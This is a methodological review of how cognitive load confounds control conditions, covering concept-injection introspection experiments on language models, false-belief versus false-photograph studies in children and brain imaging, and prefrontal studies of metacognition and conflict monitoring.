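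A model could identify a gaslight trial just by reading the prompt, which instructs it to talk about X. The models often failed to do even this, so they may have struggled with the three-answer task in general. If so, their failure is weak evidence about introspection. The false reports with two answers are better evidence for anomaly detection, because in that version the model only had to say whether an injection had occurred.

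Lindsey's injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, whereas Singh and colleagues got the best detection in Llama-3.1-70B at layer 2 of 80. That early in the network, an injected vector probably resembles an additional word in the input, which could make the two interventions hard to tell apart. They also tried later layers, but with the same range of strengths. Hidden states tend to have larger norms in later layers, so a vector of the same norm would change them proportionally less.

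### Why privileged access isn't sufficient

A model that passed the three-answer test might still not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from second-order processing.

Privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection because everything a transformer computes depends on its hidden states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses hidden states that represent the review's sentiment, but this isn't introspection because the answer is about the review. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and would depend directly on the internal state, but the rule contains nothing that represents the state as its own.

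Two earlier experiments show how a model could meet the first requirement without the second. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, and they did so better than other models trained on the same information. But a model could do this with first-order processing alone, by working out the answer it would give and then reading the property from that answer. For example, if asked whether its answer would contain an even number, it could compute the number and check.

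Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using randomly generated weights for features of products such as condos and refrigerators. The weights never appeared in the training data. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. An outside observer couldn't have inferred these weights from the question. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, without monitoring their choices as they made them.

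*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues against treating anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. A circuit that registers that something is unusual could meet the paper's criteria for an introspective report, since it represents a property of another state. Singh and colleagues would probably accept that such a circuit is possible, because they say a real monitor could represent its states without detecting whether they came from the input or an injection. They want evidence that distinguishes such a circuit from a first-order response to irregularity.

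This limits what the gaslight condition can establish. A model might monitor its states and still confuse text with injections, or it might separate the two by having learned a first-order cue for each. Singh and colleagues accept both points. They test whether reports track injections specifically, which is a weaker claim than introspection. To establish introspection, they recommend combining behavioural tests with evidence of a separate second-order process inside the model.

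### Detection circuits

Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for such a process in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model responded as the assistant it had been trained to be, and it didn't reduce to a single linear confound. One such confound would be a "yes" direction that many concept vectors happen to share, so that detection depended only on how far each vector pointed that way.

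In the model studied, many parts of the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers contribute to detecting an injected concept. "Gate" features support a default answer of no. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features, each with a small effect, respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger, and together they suppress the gates. Some evidence carriers respond to a subject such as geology, while others respond to interjections or transitions in a text. The model uses partly different circuitry to name the concept than to detect it.

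These results are good evidence against the suspicion that injections simply push the model towards answering yes. They are weaker evidence against the anomaly explanation, since Macar and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as anomaly detection. The absence of false positives doesn't count against that explanation either, because control trials contain nothing unusual, and an anomaly detector with a default answer of no would also answer no on them. It would be more informative to test whether gaslight prompts activate the same evidence carriers and suppress the same gates as injections do.

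The model's default answers may also understate its ability to detect injected concepts. Removing directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained steering vector improved it by about 75%. A low detection rate under an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Injections confined to earlier text

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped injecting a concept before they asked the model whether an injection had occurred. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token that its attention blocks can read at later positions. The researchers injected the concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an initial exchange whose wording was fixed in advance. The text did not reveal the injection, and the injection had ended before the question,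 so the model could detect it only through the stored vectors.

With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how models might access earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

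The probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This small shift does not rule out a general bias towards "yes". If we treat the averages as single probabilities, the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to the underwater question starts at 0.001%, multiplying its odds by 82 raises it to about 0.08%, which is still a shift of less than 0.2 percentage points.

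Questions with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a stronger control. They start near 50%, so multiplying the odds by 82 would raise them to almost 99%. They shifted by at most 8 percentage points, so a uniform bias can't explain the result. But questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than the question about injection did. An injection may therefore affect any answer the model is unsure about.

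Norm-matched random noise had almost no effect, and the model could often choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Its choices contained up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It almost always identified programming but never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reasonably argue that these results rule out generic noise as the explanation. But the results don't require second-order processing, because a stored "programming" vector could make the model more likely to answer "programming" to many questions.

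The prompting results partly support the anomaly explanation. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. With filler text, it reached 84% accuracy on a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. So the model can apparently detect that a concept is more active than usual without identifying the cause, much like the models that misidentified gaslight prompts as injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim second-order monitoring.

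The effect also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the explanatory document was 88.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Load in these experiments

None of these experiments compares prompts that require different numbers of simultaneous operations. In Lindsey's experiment, injection and control trials use the same prompt, so a difference in the requested task can't explain why the model reports injections more often when one is present. An injection might still change how much processing the model does, but the studies didn't measure this. The feedback task has the same format for every axis, so format can't explain why the morality labels are easier to predict.

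The gaslight condition doesn't hold load constant, because it adds a paragraph of text and an instruction to talk about a concept, which an injection trial doesn't have. If a model had treated the two conditions differently, length or load could have been part of the reason.

These experiments also measure what models report, whereas the load problem arises when researchers compare activations under different prompts. Even if a model detected every injection, the change in its activations under a monitoring prompt could come entirely from the additional operations. Testing for this requires a control matched for complexity, which applies the principle of the gaslight prompts to load.

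## False beliefs and false photographs in developmental psychology and brain imaging

Psychologists have already built a complex control of this kind, a task with the same structure as the one they wanted to study but no mental content. They were studying theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's mental states, rather than self-monitoring. The history is still useful here because the control looked well matched for years, and the dispute over whether it was resembles the one about load in language models.

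### The two tasks in parallel

In the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person thinks it is. Most four-year-olds answer correctly, while most three-year-olds name the place where the object really is.

One explanation was that young children misunderstand how minds acquire beliefs. They should then have no such trouble with representations that aren't mental. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, tested this by replacing the belief with a photograph, in a task that she published as Zaitchik in 1990. Children first practised with a real Polaroid camera, then watched puppet shows:

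| Step | False belief | False photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walter leaves his marbles on the bed and goes out | Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and photographs her |
| 2 | His mother moves them to the toybox | Ernie moves her to the bathtub |
| 3 | "Where does Walter think his marbles are?" | "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" |
| Correct answer | On the bed | On the bed |
| Typical error | In the toybox | In the bathtub |

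The children could see the back of the photograph but not the picture. If beliefs were hard only because they're mental, the photograph should have been easier. It wasn't, as the percentages of correct answers in her five experiments show:

| Experiment | Age | Belief | Photograph | "Gizmo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 54% | 46% | |
| 1 | 4 | 89% | 67% | |
| 1 | 5 | | 82% | |
| 2 | 4 | 94% | 72% | |
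| 3 | 3 | | 25% | 70% |
| 3 | 4–5 | | 63% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | | | 84% |
| 5 | 3 | 30% | 19% | |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 55% | |

In the second experiment, the children also had to say where the object was now and where it had been when the puppet took the picture. All but one could, so their errors about the photograph didn't come from forgetting where the object had been. In the fifth experiment, the children said what the photograph showed as soon as the puppet had taken it, but many still gave the wrong answer once the scene had changed.

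The "gizmo", a cardboard tube with a rod across it, was a control for processing demands. The child put in a toy, the experimenter pulled out the rod, and the toy fell into a hidden compartment. The experimenter then replaced the rod, so a second toy stayed at the top. As with the camera, the child had to keep track of two objects when the machine had acted on only one. Three-year-olds did much better on the gizmo task than on the photograph task, and Zaitchik-Samet concluded that their difficulty with the photograph was due to representation rather than a general processing limit.

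The gizmo control shows only that three-year-olds can track two objects. It doesn't show that they can handle a conflict between an earlier scene and the present one when no representation is involved. In the control, both toys are still where the child has to say they are, so the correct answer describes the present. In the photograph task, the child has to keep the two scenes apart and answer from the earlier one.

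### Embedded rules and combined relations

Two theories attribute the failures to complexity. Frye, Zelazo and Palfai proposed in 1995 that the task requires embedded rules, where one condition determines which other rule applies. If the question is about Walter, the rule for "marbles" gives the answer "bed", but if it is about the real situation, the rule gives "toybox". A child who can't embed one rule in another always uses the rule for the real situation. On this view, children should find it hard at about the same age to sort cards by colour in one game and by shape in another, although sorting cards doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind.

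Andrews, Halford and colleagues argued in 2003 that the difficulty comes from the number of things a child has to relate in one step, which they call relational complexity. "The marbles are in the toybox" relates an object to a place. To predict Walter's answer, the child has to relate the object and the place to what Walter saw. Relational complexity can also help to count the operations in a prompt.

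Both theories apply equally to the photograph task, because the correct location depends on whether the question is about the picture or the room. They therefore fit the finding that three-year-olds struggle with both tasks. They fit the four-year-olds' results less well. If the embedded structure is the main obstacle, the two tasks should be about equally hard, but four-year-olds mostly solved the belief task and did clearly worse on the photograph task in the second and fifth experiments.

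Similar average scores on the false-belief and false-photograph tasks would not prove that both depend on the same ability. Suppose that 50 of 100 children pass each task. If both tasks depend on a single ability, the same 50 children pass both. If success on one is unrelated to success on the other, only about 25 children pass both, but the average on each task is still 50%. According to *False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011), children's performance on the two tasks doesn't correlate once age is taken into account. Drawing children's attention to the back of the photograph also improves their answers, while drawing it to the person with the false belief doesn't, so children may fail the two tasks for different reasons.

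Researchers agree that the belief task makes general cognitive demands. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must remember where the object was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where someone will look, not where they should look. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006) lists working memory among the abilities the task requires, and treats the open question as whether children also need a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

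*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* tested whether working memory limits performance. Working memory didn't correlate with performance on the standard task, which has two possible answers, but it did on two versions with three possible answers (r = 0.33 and 0.28). After adjustment for age, only one of these correlations was still marginally significant (r = 0.19). The third option may add some load on working memory, though age explains much of the correlation.

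### Children with autism and false signs

The main reply to the complexity theories came from studies of children with autism. Leslie and Thaiss reported in 1992 that these children tend to fail the false-belief task but pass the photograph task, and other researchers had found the same a year earlier. If embedded rules or too many relations caused the failures, the photograph task should have been just as hard. The reply is stronger if the photograph task is actually harder, as it was for Zaitchik-Samet's four-year-olds. Children with autism would then have passed the harder task and failed the easier one, which general processing limits can't easily explain.

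However, the argument assumes that the tasks have the same structure. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, deny this because the photograph isn't actually false. It correctly shows where the object was. Walter's belief is about where the marbles are now, and it's wrong. A sign can be wrong in the same way. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* explains the difference with stories about an ice cream van, to which the table adds a sign:

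| Representation | Place it gives | Time it is about | Where the van is or was at that time | False? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia's belief | Lake | Now | Town hall | Yes |
| Julia's photograph | Pond | When she took it | Pond | No |
| An outdated sign | Lake | Now | Town hall | Yes |

Perner and Leekam report that children's success with false signs is strongly associated with their success with false beliefs. Children with autism also find a version of the sign task with misleading signals very difficult. Their difficulty may therefore extend to anything that misrepresents the present, mental or not. This weakens the case that their problem is specific to minds, but it doesn't show that complexity is the cause. A sign may be hard because it is misleading rather than because of how many relations it involves.

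Evidence from brain injury also counts against a difficulty specific to mental states. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* compared 11 patients' performance on a belief task and a photograph task designed to avoid problems with earlier versions. Patients with a selective impairment in belief reasoning were also impaired on photographs, and patients who did well on one task did well on the other. The two tasks could share a general demand that the injury made harder to meet. But an injury can also damage two separate abilities at once, so a patient who could do only one of the tasks would have been more informative than this association.

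### Belief and photograph stories in the scanner

In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) made the comparison using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They studied the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), a region on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

In Saxe and Kanwisher's first experiment, 25 adults read stories about false beliefs and stories that required an inference about a physical process. In one of the physical stories, a pot of water stays on low heat overnight and is empty in the morning. Reading times were nearly the same (6.4 and 6.5 seconds), but the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) responded more to the belief stories in 22 of the 25 people. Only the belief stories required readers to represent something false, so Saxe and Kanwisher used photographs as a control in a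 second experiment.

In one belief story, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him. In one photograph story, the wind blows an apple off a branch while a photograph of the apple on the branch is still developing. A question with two possible answers followed each story. Half of the questions were about the belief or photograph and half were about the real situation, so that participants couldn't prepare one kind of answer.

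The TPJ responded more to the belief stories. Seven people took part in both experiments, so the researchers could locate the region in each person with the first experiment and measure its response in the second. If they had selected the most responsive points and measured the effect in the same data, chance variation would have exaggerated the difference. In the second experiment, the signal rose by 1.6% for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories.

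They also controlled for the presence of a person. Stories about someone's appearance, such as one about a girl who is always the tallest in her class, produced no more TPJ activity than descriptions of objects like the planets. Stories about what someone wanted produced more activity than those descriptions, although they didn't depend on a false belief. These results fit the idea that the TPJ responds to mental content, and falseness alone can't explain them.

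Participants took longer to answer questions about photographs (2.8 seconds) than questions about beliefs (2.6 seconds). Saxe and Kanwisher argued that difficulty couldn't explain the result, because the region responded less to the harder photograph stories.

### Working memory as an alternative

This argument works only if difficulty increases TPJ activity. Callejas and colleagues cite earlier experiments, using tasks unrelated to other minds, in which activity in the right TPJ fell as working memory load rose. Saxe and Kanwisher themselves mention that demanding non-social tasks commonly reduce activity in this area. The photograph stories could therefore have produced less activity because they were harder.

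The additive model from the first section makes the problem clear. With M = 1 for belief stories, the observed difference is

c + b(L_belief − L_photograph)

If each unit of load lowers the signal by 2 (b = −2), and photograph stories have a load of 4 while belief stories have a load of 3, the second term is −2 × (3 − 4) = 2. The belief stories would then produce more activity even if mental content contributed nothing.

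Callejas and colleagues measured the difference in difficulty by having 15 adults read 24 belief stories and 24 photograph stories, one word at a time. These included 18 of the 24 stories in Saxe and Kanwisher's original set. Participants read the photograph stories more slowly. For the original set, they answered questions about photograph stories in 3.3 seconds with 85% accuracy, and questions about belief stories in 2.8 seconds with 91% accuracy.

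The belief stories also had more clauses than the photograph stories (an average of 4.3 versus 3.5), although the number of sentences was similar. Participants still read the belief stories faster. The researchers suggest that people handle beliefs more efficiently because they have practised reasoning about other minds since childhood. If so, we can't tell how demanding a story is just by counting its clauses or steps, because familiarity also matters.

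Participants also took a working memory test in which they read sentences aloud and then recalled the last word of each. People with higher scores answered every type of question faster, but scores correlated with accuracy only for questions about what the photograph showed (r = 0.53). This correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.82. Participants also made fewer errors on the other questions, which left less variation for a correlation to detect. It is therefore uncertain whether accuracy depended on working memory only for the photograph questions.

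Callejas and colleagues showed that the stories differ in difficulty, but they didn't scan anyone, so their explanation of the TPJ result is still an inference. Saxe and Kanwisher's other stories are a problem for it. A description of the planets seems no more demanding than a story about what parents want for a birthday party, yet the TPJ responded less to the description. If load alone controlled the signal, simple descriptions should have produced a relatively high response. Saxe and Kanwisher give response times only for belief and photograph questions, so this comparison relies on how demanding the stories seem.

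Results from children fit both explanations. Callejas and colleagues describe a study of children aged 6 to 11. In the younger children, the right TPJ responded about equally to belief and control stories, while in the older ones it responded selectively to mental content. Callejas and colleagues suggest that practice makes belief stories less demanding with age. The region might also become more specialised for thinking about minds.

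### False signs and later imaging studies

False signs also make a better control in the scanner than false photographs, because a sign can be wrong about the present just as a belief can. Using only the photograph control, Saxe and Kanwisher had found no difference between the left and right TPJ. But when adults read belief, photograph and sign stories, the left TPJ responded to false signs as well as to false beliefs, while activity in the right TPJ was specific to mental states. The left TPJ may therefore respond whenever two perspectives conflict.

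The result for the right TPJ is good evidence that conflicting perspectives aren't enough to explain its response. It rules out cognitive load only if the sign stories and belief stories were equally difficult, and the photograph stories had already shown that stories with similar plots can differ in difficulty.

Attention may also explain the activity in the right temporo-parietal junction. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell disputes that the region is specialised for beliefs, since shifts of attention also activate it. In later scans, activity for belief tasks and attention tasks peaked 6 to 10 mm apart, so the tasks may involve neighbouring regions instead of a single one.

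The original contrast has replicated well. *Functional neuroimaging of theory of mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) shows the average response of 63 people to belief stories compared with photograph stories, and *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* includes 15 studies with this comparison. *Taking common ground into account* found greater activity for beliefs in the TPJ on both sides and in two other regions often linked to theory of mind. These replications make it very unlikely that the difference arose by chance, but neither replication nor a larger sample removes any bias from load.

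Researchers can rely less on one imperfect control by adding a second comparison with different weaknesses. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* averages the belief contrast with a contrast between emotional and physical pain. If a region responds in both, its response is harder to explain by the difficulty of the photograph stories, but the average can also be high when only one contrast has an effect.

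Perner and Leekam dispute that the photographs are inaccurate, and the slower and less accurate answers that Callejas and colleagues recorded suggest that the false-belief and photograph stories are not equally demanding. Some researchers still treat the photograph control as fully matched. *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, a review, describes the two kinds of story as having the same structure, inaccurate content and cognitive demands.

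## Prefrontal activity for self-evaluation and for several tasks at once

Imaging studies of people judging their own performance have a problem with load similar to the one in the belief and photograph studies, which concerned other people's minds. The front of the prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, includes the frontopolar cortex at its tip and the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (RLPFC) on the outer part of each side. This region responds when people rate their confidence. It also responds when they hold one goal in mind while pursuing another, or combine several relations to solve a puzzle, although neither task requires them to judge themselves.

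### Holding one goal while pursuing another

Researchers use "branching" to mean setting a task aside, doing another, and then resuming the first. *Anterior Prefrontal Contributions to Implicit Attention Control* gives the example of a phone call interrupting a conversation. You have to remember where the conversation stopped to continue it afterwards, whereas merely switching between two tasks requires only the rules of each.

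In 1999, Etienne Koechlin and colleagues compared branching with its two ingredients. Walsh, Seal and colleagues (2009), in *An investigation of cognitive 'branching' processes in major depression*, later used the same kinds of condition with patients. The table adds the frontopolar response that Koechlin's group reported:

| Condition | Goal held for later | More than one task | Frontopolar response |
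|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | No |
| Working memory | Yes | No | No |
| Dual task | No | Yes | No |
| Branching | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This pattern is a statistical interaction. If holding a goal and doing a second task each added one unit of activity, the four conditions would give 0, 1, 1 and 2. The interaction would be zero, because the second task would add one unit whether or not people were holding a goal. The reported pattern is closer to 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the second task adds activity only if people are also holding a goal.

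*to do or not*, a news account of the experiment, adds that six people took part and that task difficulty did not influence activity in the region. Six is a small sample, but if the finding is right, matching two conditions on difficulty would not ensure that they match on branching. The prompt "Solve this problem while tracking your certainty" also requires keeping one operation in progress while attending to another. A harder problem without the instruction to track certainty could produce the same accuracy without requiring branching.

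The response to additional goals may not rise steadily either. HealthDay, a medical news service, describes an experiment in which people could earn rewards for error-free performance on one, two or three concurrent tasks. With one task, activity in the left and right medial frontal cortex together tracked the expected reward. With two, activity on the left side tracked the reward for one task and activity on the right side tracked the reward for the other. Performance on three tasks suggested that people could not handle more than two accurately. So the additive model, which assumes the same change for each unit of load, could fail between two goals and three.

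Studies of brain damage provide more direct evidence that the frontopolar cortex contributes to handling several goals. Dreher, Koechlin and colleagues (2008) found in *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking* that patients with more extensive damage to this region had more trouble managing multiple goals. Koechlin, Corrado and colleagues (2000) reported in *Dissociating the role of the medial and lateral anterior prefrontal cortex* that the region's medial and lateral parts play different roles in planning.

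### Combining relations

Christoff, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2001), in *Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involvement in Relational Integration during Reasoning*, varied the number of relations that people had to consider together. Ten volunteers saw a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing and chose the missing figure from four options. In 0-relational puzzles, nothing changed across the grid. In 1-relational puzzles, the figures changed either across the rows or down the columns. In 2-relational puzzles, they changed in both directions, so the correct answer had to fit both changes:

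| Puzzle | Correct answers | Response time | Prefrontal activity compared with the previous type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-relational | 99.6% | 2.78 s | |
| 1-relational | 96.7% | 4.19 s | No detectable increase |
| 2-relational | 85.0% | 5.66 s | Increase on both sides |

The second relation added about as much to people's response time as the first (1.47 and 1.41 seconds). If prefrontal activity had depended only on response time, it should have risen at both steps. But accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at the first step and 12 at the second, so the second increase in difficulty may have been larger.

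Christoff and colleagues also analysed the scans twice, first assuming the same response on every trial and then assuming a longer response on slower trials. Visual and parietal areas appeared only in the first analysis, which suggests that the same processes simply ran for longer there. The prefrontal increase appeared in both.

For a stricter test, the researchers selected 36 sets of three correctly answered puzzles, one of each type, with nearly equal response times. Only the left RLPFC kept the original pattern. In one right prefrontal area the order partly reversed, with more activity for 0-relational than for 2-relational puzzles. The researchers had to choose unusually slow answers to the easiest puzzles and unusually fast answers to the hardest to get an average of about 4.1 seconds for each type. A slow answer to an easy puzzle may reflect a lapse of attention, so equal times do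 not guarantee equal effort. The 36 sets also came from only ten people, so it is less certain that the result would hold for others.

The experiment is fairly good evidence against the idea that time alone explains the activity, but not against load as an explanation, because combining two relations is itself a form of load. Christoff and colleagues suggest that the left and right RLPFC manipulate information that people have generated themselves, such as relations they have just inferred. A confidence rating also uses such information, so the same process could contribute to both tasks.

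More recent optical imaging, which uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen, gave a less precise result. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* reports more activity for complex than for simple relational reasoning in 12 of 36 measurement channels, spread over prefrontal and parietal areas. When the researchers analysed whole regions instead of channels, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

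### Rating confidence and copying a rating

Fleming, Huijgen and Dolan (2012), in *Prefrontal Contributions to Metacognition in Perceptual Decision Making*, compared self-evaluation with a control in which people made the same kind of response without judging themselves. The 23 people in the analysis saw a noisy picture for a tenth of a second and decided whether it showed a face or a house. In the Report condition, they then moved a cursor along a scale to show how confident they were. In the Follow condition, they moved it to a zone marked by two lines. The computer took these zones from a random half of the person's previous ten ratings.

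| | Report | Follow |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Face or house | Face or house |
| Sensitivity of that decision (d′) | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Response | Cursor on a scale, two buttons | Cursor on a scale, two buttons |
| Time allowed for the response | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Where the answer comes from | The person's own assessment | Lines on the screen |
| Decision still relevant afterwards | Yes | No |

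The program kept accuracy near 71% by making the pictures noisier after two correct answers in a row and clearer after an error. Sensitivity was almost equal in the two conditions, so performance on the picture task can't explain a difference in brain activity. The movements themselves can't easily explain it either.

The right RLPFC and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, were more active in the Report condition than in the Follow condition. But in the Report condition, people had to keep their decision or the evidence for it in mind, assess it, and convert the assessment into a position on the scale. In the Follow condition, they could forget the picture once they had decided, and then copy a position from the screen. Fleming and colleagues call Follow the "less demanding control condition" when they discuss regions that were more active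 in it. The equal d′ values don't show that the loads were equal, because d′ measures only the picture decision, and the additional work comes afterwards. If people had rated the picture's brightness instead, they would still have had to remember the picture and use the scale, but they would have been judging the picture rather than their own decision.

Besides this comparison, Fleming and colleagues required activity to vary with confidence. In the RLPFC on both sides, the dACC and the right parietal cortex, activity was higher when people were less confident. Activity in these areas did not vary with cursor position in the Follow condition, so moving the cursor to a particular place isn't enough to produce the effect. However, the Follow positions came from ratings of earlier pictures and were unrelated to how hard the current picture was, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out a response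 to difficulty.

People were usually less confident when they took longer to decide whether a picture showed a face or a house (average r = −0.32). Confidence was still related to activity in the right RLPFC after adjustment for decision time (p = 0.028), so slow decisions can't fully account for the relation. But the adjustment covers only the time people spent on the face-or-house decision, and they may also have thought longer about their confidence rating when they were unsure.

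The third requirement was that the relation between activity and confidence should be stronger in people whose confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their errors. Of the four areas, only the right RLPFC met it (r = −0.47, p = 0.025). The sign is negative because activity falls as confidence rises. A simple load explanation wouldn't predict a link with monitoring accuracy, so this is the most specific of the three results. It is also statistically fragile. With 23 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to −0.07, and correcting for the four areas tested would require p below 0.0125. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such correction.

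### Other evidence on metacognition

*Thinking about thinking* (Vaccaro and Fleming, 2018) combined 47 imaging studies to find where their reported peaks of activity coincided. The medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the insula were associated with confidence in both decision-making and memory tasks. An area in the right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was specific to decision-making. The prefrontal findings therefore don't depend on one laboratory or one kind of task. But if most of the studies compared a rating task with an easier one, or unsure answers with confident ones, combining them would not remove the bias from load.

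Comparisons between two kinds of self-evaluation are less vulnerable to this bias because both include a rating. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) matched a perceptual task and a memory task on stimuli and performance, and found both shared and task-specific patterns of activity. The shared patterns could come from producing any rating. The task-specific patterns are harder to explain this way, although they could reflect the different kinds of evidence people assess.

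In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) found that patients with anterior prefrontal damage judged their perceptual decisions less accurately but judged their memory normally. If the damage had only made it harder to do a task and also rate it, memory ratings should have suffered too, unless they were less demanding. This counts against a general load explanation, at least for perceptual confidence. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a review, also describes studies in which magnetic stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex made metacognition less accurate without affecting task performance. These results are somewhat less specific to metacognition, because reduced capacity might impair the rating before it impairs the task.

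*Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* links self-evaluation and task performance to different areas of the prefrontal cortex. In an anterior lateral area, activity correlated across people with how well they judged themselves (r = 0.58) but not significantly with how well they did the task (r = 0.20). In a medial frontopolar area, the pattern was reversed (r = −0.26 for self-judgement and 0.41 for the task). A single load signal in both areas would probably not produce opposite patterns. For self-judgement, the difference between the two areas was also significant in a direct test.

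Qiu, Su and colleagues (2018) had people make a decision and then decide again (*The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*). They used the second decision to study metacognition and found that the anterior prefrontal cortex, including the dACC, was involved. Load could again explain this result, because someone who decides again may keep the first answer in mind and compare it with a new one.

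### Conflict monitoring and time on task

The dACC is part of a larger medial frontal area whose role in monitoring is also disputed. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and the medial frontal cortex is more active on these incongruent trials. According to the conflict-monitoring theory, it is more active because it detects competition between responses.

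Grinband, Savitsky and colleagues (2010), in *The Dorsal Medial Frontal Cortex is Sensitive to Time on Task*, argued that dorsal medial frontal activity increases with the time people spend on a trial. Incongruent trials take longer, so a process with no role in detecting conflict could be more active on them. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* describes the same confound and notes that medial frontal activity correlates strongly with reaction time.

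Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* (2011) that Grinband and colleagues had wrongly assumed more conflict on every incongruent trial than on any congruent one. Conflict can vary within each type, so a slow congruent trial might involve a lot of it. They also argued that the simulations were flawed, and that a proper simulation of their own theory predicts the results that Grinband and colleagues had presented against it.

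A small example shows why reaction time alone can't settle this. Suppose that conflict C determines both activity and reaction time:

activity = 2C

reaction time = 500 + 50C milliseconds

A trial with C = 4 then takes 700 ms and produces an activity of 8, whether it is congruent or incongruent. Comparing congruent and incongruent trials that both take 700 ms shows no difference in activity. These trials also have the same conflict, so the result does not favor time on task over conflict as the explanation. Adjusting for reaction time can thus remove part of the effect under study.

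Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 24 adults on a task with interference and on a task with only one possible response. Reaction times still vary in the second task, but there are no competing responses to monitor. They concluded that the additional activity on incongruent trials fits time on task better than response conflict.

Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick had also objected that "time on task" relates a measurement to brain activity without naming a psychological process. Weissman and Carp mention sustained attention, arousal and effort as candidates, but these are different processes, so the objection still has some force. The findings also conflict. *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict* (Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues, 2015) reports that activations related to conflict between eye movements were not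 sensitive to time on task.

In *Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex*, Yeung and Nieuwenhuis describe another explanation, a theory in which the anterior cingulate cortex learns how likely errors are and receives monitoring signals from elsewhere. It would then be active during demanding tasks without doing the monitoring itself. These explanations could also account for the dACC activity in the Report condition, since people may have spent longer rating their confidence than copying a position.

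### From an active region to a process

Researchers call it reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a region that a particular process took place. How strong the conclusion is depends on how often other processes activate the same region. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

where M is metacognition and A is activity in the region. Suppose that the region is active in 80% of tasks with metacognition, and that metacognition is as likely as not before anyone looks at the scan. If only 10% of tasks without metacognition activate the region, then

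P(M | A) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89

If 70% of them do, the result is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.35) = 0.53, hardly more than the initial 0.5. Easy control tasks can therefore make the region look much more selective than it is. The 10% figure might be accurate for tasks with a single simple operation, while the 70% figure applies to tasks that require branching or relational integration. The 70% figure is the relevant one for a metacognitive task that also has several operations.

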